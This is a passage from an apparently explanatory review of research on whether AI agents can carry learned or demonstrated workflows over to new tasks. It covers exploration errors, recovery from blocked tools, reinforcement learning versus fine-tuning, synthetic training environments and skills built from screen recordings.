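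These models were tiny by current standards, and they had to write out the whole route without reasoning first or seeing where each move took them. An office agent sees a new screen after every action and can keep notes. The maps were also only partly new because the models had already learned their layout. A comparable agent would know two expense programs well, learn to file claims in one, and then file claims of the same length in the other.

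Larger agents also do worse on longer tasks. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks that each required at least five calls to software tools. Accuracy generally fell as the minimum number of calls rose, although longer tasks may be harder for other reasons too.

The email with a refund and two receipts is this kind of problem. An agent that can file each item separately may still lose track of which ones it has filed, and a recording of a single receipt doesn't show how to keep track. If the map result applies here, recording an email with two or three receipts would help a user more than recording several more emails with one receipt each.

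### Agents often explore too little

An agent repeating a demonstrated workflow has little to find out, because the demonstration already shows the right folder and form. On a new workflow, it may have to look for a refund policy or find out who approves invoices. An agent that is bad at exploring can therefore appear competent until the workflow changes.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, tested 13 models on partly hidden grid maps. The agent had to find tasks and complete them in the right order. The tasks had meaningless names such as "YK2A", so general knowledge was no help. The researchers counted a move as an error if it took the agent no closer to any useful place or added to needless circling over ground it had already covered. They classed the error as exploration if the agent needed to search new ground,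 as exploitation if it already knew of a task it could complete, and as both if either searching or completing a task would have been reasonable.

Models that made more exploration errors succeeded less often. On a logarithmic scale, these errors accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates between models ($R^2 = 0.947$), compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors. This relationship is partly due to the design, since no agent could finish without finding the hidden tasks. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded every time, so poor exploration does not limit all language models.

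Simple changes also helped the weaker models. A one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, while one favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of what it had discovered, its success rate rose to 92.6%. Much of its trouble therefore came from poor record-keeping, and the software around a model can keep those records instead.

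Agents that explore poorly often settle on an early option and stay with it. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden function. They often found a local peak early and spent most of their remaining queries near it. Simple search strategies consistently beat them. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in an agent that could delegate work to either of two others over 50 rounds. The agent usually committed to one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it chose the worse one and never reconsidered.

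Language models have an advantage when the options have meaningful names. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that the models were useful for exploring large sets of such options because they could suggest good candidates. An office agent that needs a refund policy can look first in a folder called "Finance policies". It is more likely to go wrong if nothing on the screen shows that a policy exists.

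### Routines can persist after conditions change

A taught workflow can also fail because something that worked in the recording no longer works. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 questions, each of which could be answered in at least two ways using a library of 4,450 software functions. The test disabled the first function the agent called, so the agent had to find another way. All the models tested became less accurate, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents often identified the right function but then failed to pursue an alternative when it returned an error. They had more difficulty when there were more functions to search. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may recover better.

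*PlanBench-XL* includes newer models and harder tasks. Its agents search among 1,665 tools and use the result of one to call the next. Liu and colleagues blocked some of the tools that led to a solution, always leaving at least one route open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks without blocking and about 30% when only one route remained. When the remaining route was the longest, it solved 11.4%.

Accuracy also depended on how the blocked tools failed. Some returned an error message, some did a related but different job, and others returned a useless value without warning. For example, a tool that should have reported a refund's status returned "tuna". Accuracy was lowest with these silent failures, and agents were more likely to pass a bad value to another tool, so one unnoticed failure could spread through the rest of the run.

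Liu and colleagues examined failed runs without blocking and found that in 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never progressed again. Across the four models they analysed, agents had already found at least one useful tool in 78% of the cases where they made an unhelpful call. The agents tended to choose tools from their latest searches, even when an earlier search had turned up a better one. Only 3% of failures across the four models involved an agent that got back on course and then failed. This figure excludes runs in which the agent recovered and succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover.

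Most models gained less than five percentage points from being told to keep exploring, even though the message also revealed that their answer was wrong. The researchers sent this message when an agent was about to give a wrong answer under blocking, up to five times per task.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, examined what happens when an agent's own successful routine stops working. The test is based on a psychological one in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent worked through 90 scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and on most of the test's branches the working group changed after requests 15, 40 and 65. The agent was not told about these changes, but calls to the wrong group failed.

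Ye's main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sent half its calls to the right group after each of two changes would score 0.25. Ye also tested adding an instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded and switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Requests completed after a change to a never-used group | Score, normal prompt | Score, added instruction |
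|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Under the normal prompt, GPT-5.5 completed most requests despite its low score, because it called the working group along with the others. The extra calls were unnecessary. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more often left out the working group. The added instruction greatly changed the results of the two more capable models and hardly affected the other two.

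The agents in Ye's test formed their routines during the session, without a demonstration. A recorded workflow could strengthen the tendency to persist, since it gives the agent a routine before the first step and an apparent reason to trust it. It could also weaken that tendency if it included what to do when a step fails. Ye's experiment did not compare agents with and without a recording under the same tool changes, which would be needed to test this.

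### Some failures occur on tasks the agent can do

In all of these explanations, the agent lacks a rule, practice at longer tasks or a better way of exploring. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) offers a rival explanation for many failures. Language models choose their actions partly at random, so an agent that can do a task can still go off course on a particular run.

Lee used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 realistic office and technical tasks that 22 models attempted three times each. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on at least one run and failed on at least one other. Lee treats these mixed results as a natural experiment. The model, task and starting conditions were identical, so chance must have produced the first difference between the runs.

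For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set $C$ of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by related models. A run that used the set of tools $R$ then received this score:

$$A = \frac{|R \cap C|}{|R \cup C|}$$

The score is the number of tools that the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, a run that used all three usual tools and two others would score 3/5, or 0.6. On average, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs by the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a difference of this size corresponds to a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher.

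Successful and failed runs had statistically indistinguishable scores through the first half, and the gap became clear only towards the end. Deviations also tended to follow one another. After an agent called a tool outside the usual set, the probability that its next call was also outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. For example, two runs began with the same four calls, but one succeeded in six steps while the other made dozens of unnecessary searches and failed after 38 steps.

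This fits the idea of compounding errors, but the causal claim is weaker than the title of Lee's paper suggests. Two runs may differ by chance, but that doesn't show that leaving the usual path caused the failure. An agent might misread a file, get stuck, and only then try unusual tools, in which case the deviation would be a symptom of the earlier mistake. Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured event during a run could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back to the usual path.

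Lee also estimates that if a monitor restarted the lowest-scoring third of runs when they were three quarters complete, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate comes from a statistical model rather than actual restarts, and it assumes that each restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. An ordinary restart might help less, since the average success rate across all the mixed cases was about 49%. In an office, the agent might also have sent the claim before the monitor intervened.

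The same data don't show that the rival explanation, unreliability, accounts for most failures. In 65% of the combinations of model and task, the model failed all three attempts. Only about 15% of failed runs were on tasks that the same model solved on another attempt. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the most successful model in the data, the share was about a quarter. The true share is probably higher, because three attempts are too few to identify every task that a model can do. An agent with a 20% chance of success would fail all three about half the time.

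### Does a new workflow have a usual path?

When many agents have already completed a task, Lee's method gives a monitor their usual path to compare a new run against. A new workflow has no successful runs from which to calculate that path in advance. Its steps may still have some order, since an agent has to read the refund policy before applying it, but a monitor can't use an unknown path to decide when to step in.

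The recording of the old workflow is a poor substitute for a known path through the new one. It could serve for another taxi receipt, but a correct run on the email with a refund has to depart from it. A monitor that treated every departure as a warning would restart the agent just as it began to adapt. The tests with blocked tools create the same problem, because the only successful route may be one that agents rarely use.

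Repeated runs on the new workflow can help distinguish the explanations. Suppose an agent receives a supplier's invoice 20 times and wrongly sends it to Anna every time. This consistency suggests that it has learned the wrong rule, and restarting it won't help. If it sends the invoice correctly ten times and makes various mistakes the other ten, unreliability is more plausible. But mixed results can also come from an ambiguous recording. An agent that doesn't know who approves invoices may guess Anna on some runs and the finance department on others.

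The more decisive test is to supply the missing fact. The tester would run the agent on the new workflow under three conditions: as before, with a restart after signs of trouble, and with one added sentence stating who approves invoices. If the added sentence brings success close to 100%, the agent could do the task but lacked a rule. If the sentence changes little but restarts help, the problem is unreliability. If neither helps, the task may be too long or too difficult for the agent.

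Missing information clearly matters in some tests. Shepard and Salimans's hint sheets removed most of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on AutomationBench, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made a GPT-5 agent more consistent on OSWorld by clarifying its instructions. But neither experiment involved a workflow the agent had learned from a recording, where the missing information might be why the user did something on screen.

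## Does training on examples or by trial and error carry over to new tasks?

Developers can train an agent's weights in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the behaviour that earns reward. Both methods can raise scores on the kind of task used in training by tens of percentage points. Gains on new kinds of task are usually much smaller, and the variety of the training tasks seems to affect these gains at least as much as the choice of method.

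### What each method optimises

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations. Each one has an instruction $x$, the expert's actions $a_t^*$ and the history $h_t^*$ that the expert had seen before each action. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise the log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid x, h_t^*)\right]$$

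The logarithm is 0 when the model gives the expert's action a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training therefore pushes the model towards the expert's action at each step, even though several rules may fit those actions equally well. The model also trains only on situations the expert reached, which can lead to the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues analysed.

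Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own runs:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ is its reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t)\right]$$

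The sum is the change that would make the actions in a run more likely. The gradient for fine-tuning contains the same sum, but it uses the expert's actions and isn't multiplied by a reward. In this basic form, reinforcement learning amounts to training the model to imitate its own runs, weighted by their reward.

Developers often compare several runs on the same task. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, sample eight runs per task, subtract the average reward from each run's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them, so this method needs tasks the model can sometimes do.

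There are good reasons to expect reinforcement learning to transfer better than training on examples. The model practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and it can earn reward by any route that works, so it doesn't need to copy an expert's incidental habits. But reward can't correct a shortcut that always works in training. If Anna approves every training claim, a model that sends every claim to Anna earns full reward. With either method, training rules out a wrong procedure only if it fails on some of the training tasks.

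### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rules. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used the same amount of computation.

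| Test with changed rules | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text (tasks solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images (tasks solved) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In the card game, fine-tuning lowered accuracy under the new rule by far more than reinforcement learning raised it, and reinforcement learning still solved only about 15% of tasks. Reinforcement learning had a larger advantage when the rules stayed the same and the surroundings changed. After training on routes in New York, the model's accuracy in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with fine-tuning.

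The contrast is less clean than the title suggests, because reinforcement learning depended on fine-tuning. Without initial fine-tuning, the base model gave long, unstructured answers that the software could not score, and every attempt at reinforcement learning failed. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's ability to follow new rules. Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model received feedback during the task. It added 6.0 points on the changed card game when the model could revise its answer up to ten times after a checking program responded, compared with 0.5 points when it had only one try.

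*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the collapse and found a likely cause. It used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt assigned a number to each move. When the researchers kept the numbers in the prompt but had the software accept only the old words, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions, because they had never changed during training.

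Lin and colleagues made two changes to the training data. They gave the moves random new names in every example, and they added written reasoning before each answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban:

| Training | Original puzzles | Moves named by numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Reasoning and answers | 100% | 80% | 28% |
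| Reasoning and answers, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varying the names taught the model to read the instructions but did not help with harder puzzles. Adding reasoning helped with both. On Chu and colleagues' changed card rule, varying the names and adding reasoning together raised success from 6% to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better in one case, a card game with five cards instead of four. Llama-3.1-8B solved 37% of those games after reinforcement learning and 23% after fine-tuning on the improved data.

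This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can do more than memorise. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned model copied written reasoning from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. They also list no reinforcement-learning run with varied names, and they picked the best version of each model by its average score on the reported tests.

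In both studies, the prompt stated the new rule. If an expense agent's instructions say that hotel claims go to the finance department, varied training should make it more likely to follow them. Neither study tested cases where nobody has written the rule down.

### Practice in one environment

Xi and colleagues tested how far reinforcement learning carries over when an agent has to act over many steps. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five text environments: ALFWorld, the simulated household; WebShop, the simulated store; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft; and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid and handles objects. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over eight runs per task.

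Within one environment, training on easy tasks helped a lot with hard ones. Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. After that model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. The 3B model's score on hard ALFWorld tasks rose from 8.0 to 82.0 after training on easy ones. In SearchQA, however, the 7B model's score on hard tasks rose only from 10.4 to 21.1. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards often worked best. In BabyAI, this order gave the 3B model an overall score of 89.3, compared with 87.3 after easy tasks alone and 86.0 after hard tasks alone.

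The gains were much smaller in environments where the agent had not trained:

| Training environment | 3B: gain there | 3B: average gain elsewhere | 7B: gain there | 7B: average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

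On average, the 3B model gained 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in other environments. The 7B model gained 41 and 3.4 points, respectively. Most of what the models learned was therefore specific to one environment, even though reinforcement learning had let them find their own way of doing the tasks.

Transfer was larger when two environments needed the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score only from 31.2 to 33.3.

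Training on one task could also lower scores on another. After training on BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the model came to depend on that list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-5-mini, sort the failed runs by cause. In failed WebShop runs, agents trained there forgot or contradicted their earlier steps 4.3% of the time, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. So an agent that has learned to keep track of its work in one setting can still lose track in another.

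Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training Llama-3.1-8B in one environment mostly made it worse in others. For example, training on ALFWorld cut its success rate on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%, whereas both of Xi and colleagues' models improved on WebShop after training on ALFWorld. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Llama had almost never succeeded on WebShop until the researchers briefly trained it there with reinforcement learning, so training on ALFWorld may have erased a skill it had only just acquired.

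Liu, Guan and colleagues then tried to limit the damage by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, to the observations in about half of the training runs, so the model had to practise picking out what mattered. After training on Sokoban, its success rate on WebShop was 24.8% with the added text and 15.0% without it. But the technique mostly preserved existing abilities rather than adding to them. In 14 of the 15 comparisons reported, the model trained with added text still did worse in the new environment than it had before training.

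Fine-tuning an agent before reinforcement learning limited later performance losses in the environments it covered but left the agent more prone to losses in others. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, success on ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8% without prior fine-tuning, but only from 21.9% to 17.0% with fine-tuning that included ALFWorld runs. Success on Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data, stayed at about 12.5% without fine-tuning and fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. A company that fine-tunes an agent on its expense system could therefore make the agent worse at work that the examples leave out.

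### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. By the end, its score in the first environment had dropped by only about 2 points on average. For example, its WebShop score went from 86.5 to 86.3 after it trained on TextCraft. In the second environment, it scored about 2 points lower on average than a model trained only there, and higher in only 5 of the 20 pairs. The researchers describe this result slightly more favourably, concluding that the second round of training generally matched or beat training in that environment alone.

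Scores in the three environments that the model had not trained in matter more for new workflows. Averaged over all the pairs, the model gained 3.8 points there, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. A second environment added very little on average, though individual results varied widely. The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0.

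The researchers also trained the model on a random mix of tasks from all five environments. The model did well in all five, with results similar to training on them in sequence. This is useful to a developer who knows which five systems an agent will use, but it is not evidence of transfer to a sixth, because the model had trained in every environment used in the test.

### Many synthetic environments and larger models

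Two environments may be too few. Building realistic ones by hand is expensive, so researchers now use language models to generate software, data and tasks in bulk. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues generated 64 simulated apps for purposes such as shopping, finance and messaging. The apps had 10,472 functions that an agent could call, and the researchers created 458,752 tasks for them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on successful attempts at the tasks by GLM-5.2, a stronger model.

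They then tested the models on three benchmarks with other apps and tasks. AppWorld and ASTRA-Bench simulate a personal assistant that works across several apps, and BFCL tests multi-step use of software functions.

| Success rate before → after training | 4B model | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder set | 14.7% → 66.4% | 26.4% → 77.0% | 61.5% → 81.5% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 27.3% → 51.1% | 39.3% → 53.6% | 54.4% → 65.0% |
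| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4% → 74.2% | 71.8% → 76.8% | 80.2% → 82.3% |

These gains are far larger than those Xi and colleagues found in environments the model had not trained on, and they came from supervised fine-tuning alone. The new tasks were also closer to the training tasks, since switching to a different set of apps changes much less than moving from a grid world to an online shop. Some of the improvement may come from skill with the standard commands for finding apps and reading their documentation, which the models practised during training. The benefit was smaller for the 27B model, which could already do much of the work.

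Szot and colleagues trained 849 models to find out which kinds of variety helped. The number of training tasks is $N = A \cdot T \cdot S$, where $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ is the number of instructions per app, and $S$ is the number of starting databases per instruction. In the expense case, raising $S$ would give the agent the same request with a different mailbox. For the 9B model, eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, while 64 apps were clearly better with 4,096 or more. When there were more tasks, using several databases per instruction also worked better than adding instructions.

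The researchers summarised the results in a formula for each model size:

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

$\hat{P}$ is the predicted score from 0 to 1, $D$ is the amount of distracting data in each database, and $\sigma$ is a function whose output stays between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The left-hand factor sets a ceiling that rises with the number of apps, databases and distractions. The right-hand factor describes how close the model gets to that ceiling as the number of instructions per app grows. On training runs with up to 16 times more computation than those used for fitting, the formula's average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. Adding more tasks in the same few apps therefore brings limited benefits, much as Tong and colleagues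 found with repeated solutions to the same maths problems.

A more varied mix of training tasks gave larger models only a modest advantage. Szot and colleagues compared two sets of 32,768 tasks, one with 32 apps and 1,024 instructions per app, the other with 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, and more databases and distractions. On AppWorld, the more varied set raised the 4B model's score from 38.4% to 45.0%, but the 27B model's only from 73.8% to 74.1%. Poorly matched data could do harm even in large amounts. Training on Nemotron-Agentic, an existing set of about 335,000 runs with simulated software, lowered models' scores in five of eight comparisons.

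Other projects found that training in more environments helps. *Agent-World* (2026) used reinforcement learning in 1,978 environments and found that performance rose with the number of environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and reported improvements on BFCL as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 to 85. It describes the smaller gain in the last step as diminishing returns, but that step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) found that agents that operate apps through the screen improved steadily as the number of training environments rose from 240 to 969. However, the test environments came from the same generator, so this result does not show whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of environments.

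*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) provides the clearest evidence from a much larger model, with hundreds of billions of parameters. When DeepSeek trained a fine-tuned version of the model with reinforcement learning on only synthetic agent tasks, the model's scores rose substantially on three benchmarks of tool use and customer service. A version that received reinforcement learning only in coding and search environments did not improve on those benchmarks. As with small models, practice at one kind of agent work did not automatically carry over to another, but varied practice did transfer to new tests.

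DeepSeek has since moved training closer to ordinary office work by turning failures that its employees report into environments based on real workflows (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). *Skill2Env* (2026) instead generates environments from written skills, and found that fine-tuning on 1,500 high-scoring runs improved results on a broad range of agent benchmarks. As developers cover more workflows this way, a task that is new to a user will more often resemble one the model has practised.

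### Models trained to recombine steps

To handle an email with a refund and two receipts, an agent has to arrange familiar steps in a new way. Some researchers train models specifically to do this. The model writes a workflow as a short program made of reusable operations, called operators, such as drafting an answer, revising it or combining several answers. Another model then runs the program. The tests so far mostly use self-contained questions in maths, coding, reading and science, so the right workflow doesn't depend on a company's unwritten rules.

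Luo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Synthesis*, trained a system of this kind called MetaFlow. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,300 example workflows for four sets of questions, which taught it to write valid programs. They then used reinforcement learning with four different collections of operators, rewarding each workflow according to the share of sample problems it solved. Since one workflow had to serve many problems, a trick that worked on only one earned little reward. Changing the collections also encouraged the model to read the operators' descriptions, much as random names made Lin and colleagues' model read its instructions.

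MetaFlow did fairly well on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems it was not trained on. It solved 61.0%, compared with 53.8% for the best hand-designed method and 64.4% for ScoreFlow, a system that writes a separate workflow for every problem. But MetaFlow had trained on easier maths problems, so this was a new task in a familiar subject. The researchers also generated 20 workflows and chose the best one using 50 problems with known answers.

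A new operator was much harder. Luo and colleagues gave MetaFlow a document search tool it had never used and asked for 100 workflows to answer questions that require several facts. Thirty-one of the workflows failed completely. Average accuracy was 29%, or about 42% without those failures, compared with 46% for a simple method that searched and then answered. The best workflow reached 74%, but the system needed 76 attempts to produce one that beat the simple method. MetaFlow can therefore use an unfamiliar operator well if someone can test many candidates. In an office, that would require a set of past cases with known outcomes and a safe place to run the workflows.

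*Learning to Compose* takes a different approach and stores reusable parts in the model's weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation*, call their system CapFlow. It keeps the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fixed and learns eight small adjustments to them. For a task $q$, it changes each adapted weight matrix $M$ as follows:

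$$M(q) = M + \sum_{k=1}^{8}\alpha_k(q)\,\Delta B_k$$

Each $\Delta B_k$ is one of the learned adjustments. A small network computes the mixing weights $\alpha_k(q)$ from the task, and the system uses only the three adjustments with the largest weights. To judge how much an adjustment contributes to a successful or failed workflow, the researchers remove it and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write that workflow. They then train the network to favour adjustments that contribute to successful workflows and avoid those that contribute to failed ones.

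CapFlow was trained on reasoning, coding and maths but not on science. On two sets of science questions, GPT-4o-mini solved 41.6% and 42.4% using CapFlow's workflows, compared with 28.4% and 34.2% when it answered directly. AFlow, which improves a workflow over up to 20 rounds of testing, scored almost the same as CapFlow did with one attempt.

When Wang, Xu and colleagues trained the system only to imitate workflows, it scored 87.0% on reasoning tasks, almost as high as the full method's 87.6%. The gap was wider when the subject changed to science, where imitation alone scored 35.7% and the full method scored 42.0%. However, the full method's science score fell to about 38% when the researchers used four or sixteen adjustments instead of eight.

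The benefit also depended on the new subject. CapFlow solved 59.9% of MATH problems when its training included that dataset and 54.3% when it did not. GPT-4o-mini solved 51.6% by answering directly, so leaving MATH out of training removed about two thirds of CapFlow's improvement.

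## Can an agent follow a recorded demonstration when the task changes?

An agent can use a recorded demonstration without further training, because software turns the recording into text that the model reads as it works. In the largest controlled test of changed tasks, agents kept most of the demonstration's benefit when the new task involved different names, values or constraints in the same application. There is little evidence about larger changes, and the biggest published gains come from tests in which the agent repeated the exact task in the recording.

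### From a screen recording to a written procedure

A raw recording contains little that an agent can reuse. The log may show a click 886 pixels from the left edge of the screen, but that position is no longer useful once a window moves, so the first step is to work out what each click was for. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) logs every mouse and keyboard event, merges single keystrokes into typed words, and draws a red cross on the screenshot where the user clicked. A model that reads images then describes the visible screen, the user's likely intention, the action and the expected result.

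*Work2Skill* also records accessibility data, the names and roles that programs give to their buttons and fields. This data can identify a click at some position as a click on the "Calendar" button. With skills written from the full recordings, GPT-5.5 scored 85.3 on 64 office and everyday tasks, 10.5 points more than without skills. Removing any one of the still images, the control names, or the keyboard log (together with the marks on the images) lowered the score by 5.0 to 10.6 points, about half to all of that gain.

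The next step is to divide the recorded actions into subtasks. *UI-Mate*, a paper from Tencent, reports that an agent shown a whole demonstration at once could lose its place and follow steps from a later stage. In one of the paper's recordings, a user makes a character in a simple computer game fire bullets. A model grouped the recording's 323 actions into seven subtasks.

The hardest part is separating the rules from the incidental details. In *Work2Skill*, a model reads the instruction for the recorded task, then alternates between reviewing the recording and revising its draft of a skill. The guidelines require the model to leave out screen positions, timestamps and misclicks, and to replace names and dates with descriptions. The model must keep calculations, thresholds, quantities, the order of steps and the final checks. If the recording leaves a point unclear, the model should write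 a condition that the agent can check on the screen, or state the limitation.

A skill made from a recording can retain incidental details. In one recording, a user books a restaurant table for ten and picks three other restaurants in case the first is full. The resulting skill treats the restaurant, date, party size and note as inputs, but several of its steps still refer to restaurants in the Scranton area, so a user planning a dinner in another city could get the wrong suggestions. The skill also tells the agent to keep the website's default time if the task doesn't mention one. This guess is sensible but has the same weakness as a guess about the untouched currency field in the expense recording.

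How much a skill helps depends heavily on which model writes it. Without any skill, GPT-5.5 scored 74.7. It scored 85.3 with skills it had written itself, but only 75.8 with skills that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same recordings.

*Work2Skill* never runs a draft skill to see whether it works. *TutorialGUI* (2026), which starts from official software tutorials instead of recordings, runs its drafts in the real program and corrects them. *ALLOY* (2025) shows the user the inferred procedure as a diagram that she can inspect and refine. For a company's unwritten rules, the user's check is more useful than a test run, since a claim sent to the wrong approver may go through without an error message.

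### Following every step or adapting the plan

*Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) is designed to follow the recording strictly. Each recorded action becomes one written instruction, and the agent carries out the instructions in order. One component finds the right place on the screen, and another writes the code for the click. A verifier then compares screenshots from before and after the action. If the step failed, a further component tries to restore the earlier screen so that the agent can try again.

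An agent has good reasons to follow the recorded steps closely. Every decision it makes for itself is another chance to make a mistake, and the user's way may be the only one that works. Li and colleagues give the example of a user whose passwords are stored in Firefox. An agent that opens another browser may be unable to place her order.

Li and colleagues tested their system on 20 OSWorld tasks, sampled from 130 that three leading open agents had all failed. The system completed 12 of the 20 (60%) when given a human recording of each exact task. It completed nine without the component that restores the screen, and eight when the verifier was also removed. The other agents' score of 0% isn't a fair baseline, because the tasks were chosen from those they had failed. Li and colleagues did not run the system without the recordings, so it is unknown how much the recordings helped. Many of the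 failures occurred because the agent clicked in the wrong place despite having a detailed description of the target.

Strictly following a demonstration works poorly when the task changes. One of the instruction lists, for example, includes typing the folder name "Liked Authors" and clicking four particular researchers' names. An agent that followed the taxi recording this strictly would enter 42 dollars for every receipt. Li and colleagues suggest that small edits could often adapt a demonstration to similar tasks, but they didn't test this.

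ShowUI-Aloha, from January 2026, uses the recording as a flexible reference. Before each action, a planner receives the goal, the current screenshot, the history of the run and the matching part of the recording. It then outputs the next action and the expected result. If the screen shows a different result, the planner makes a new plan.

For each of 361 OSWorld tasks, the test also used a recording of a person doing a modified version, and the agent then attempted the original once. For example, one task was to copy all files with names ending in "failed.ipynb" to another folder while preserving the folder structure. The recording showed a person copying a single picture to another folder. This recording covered the basic operation, but the agent had to work out how to find all the files and keep them in their subfolders.

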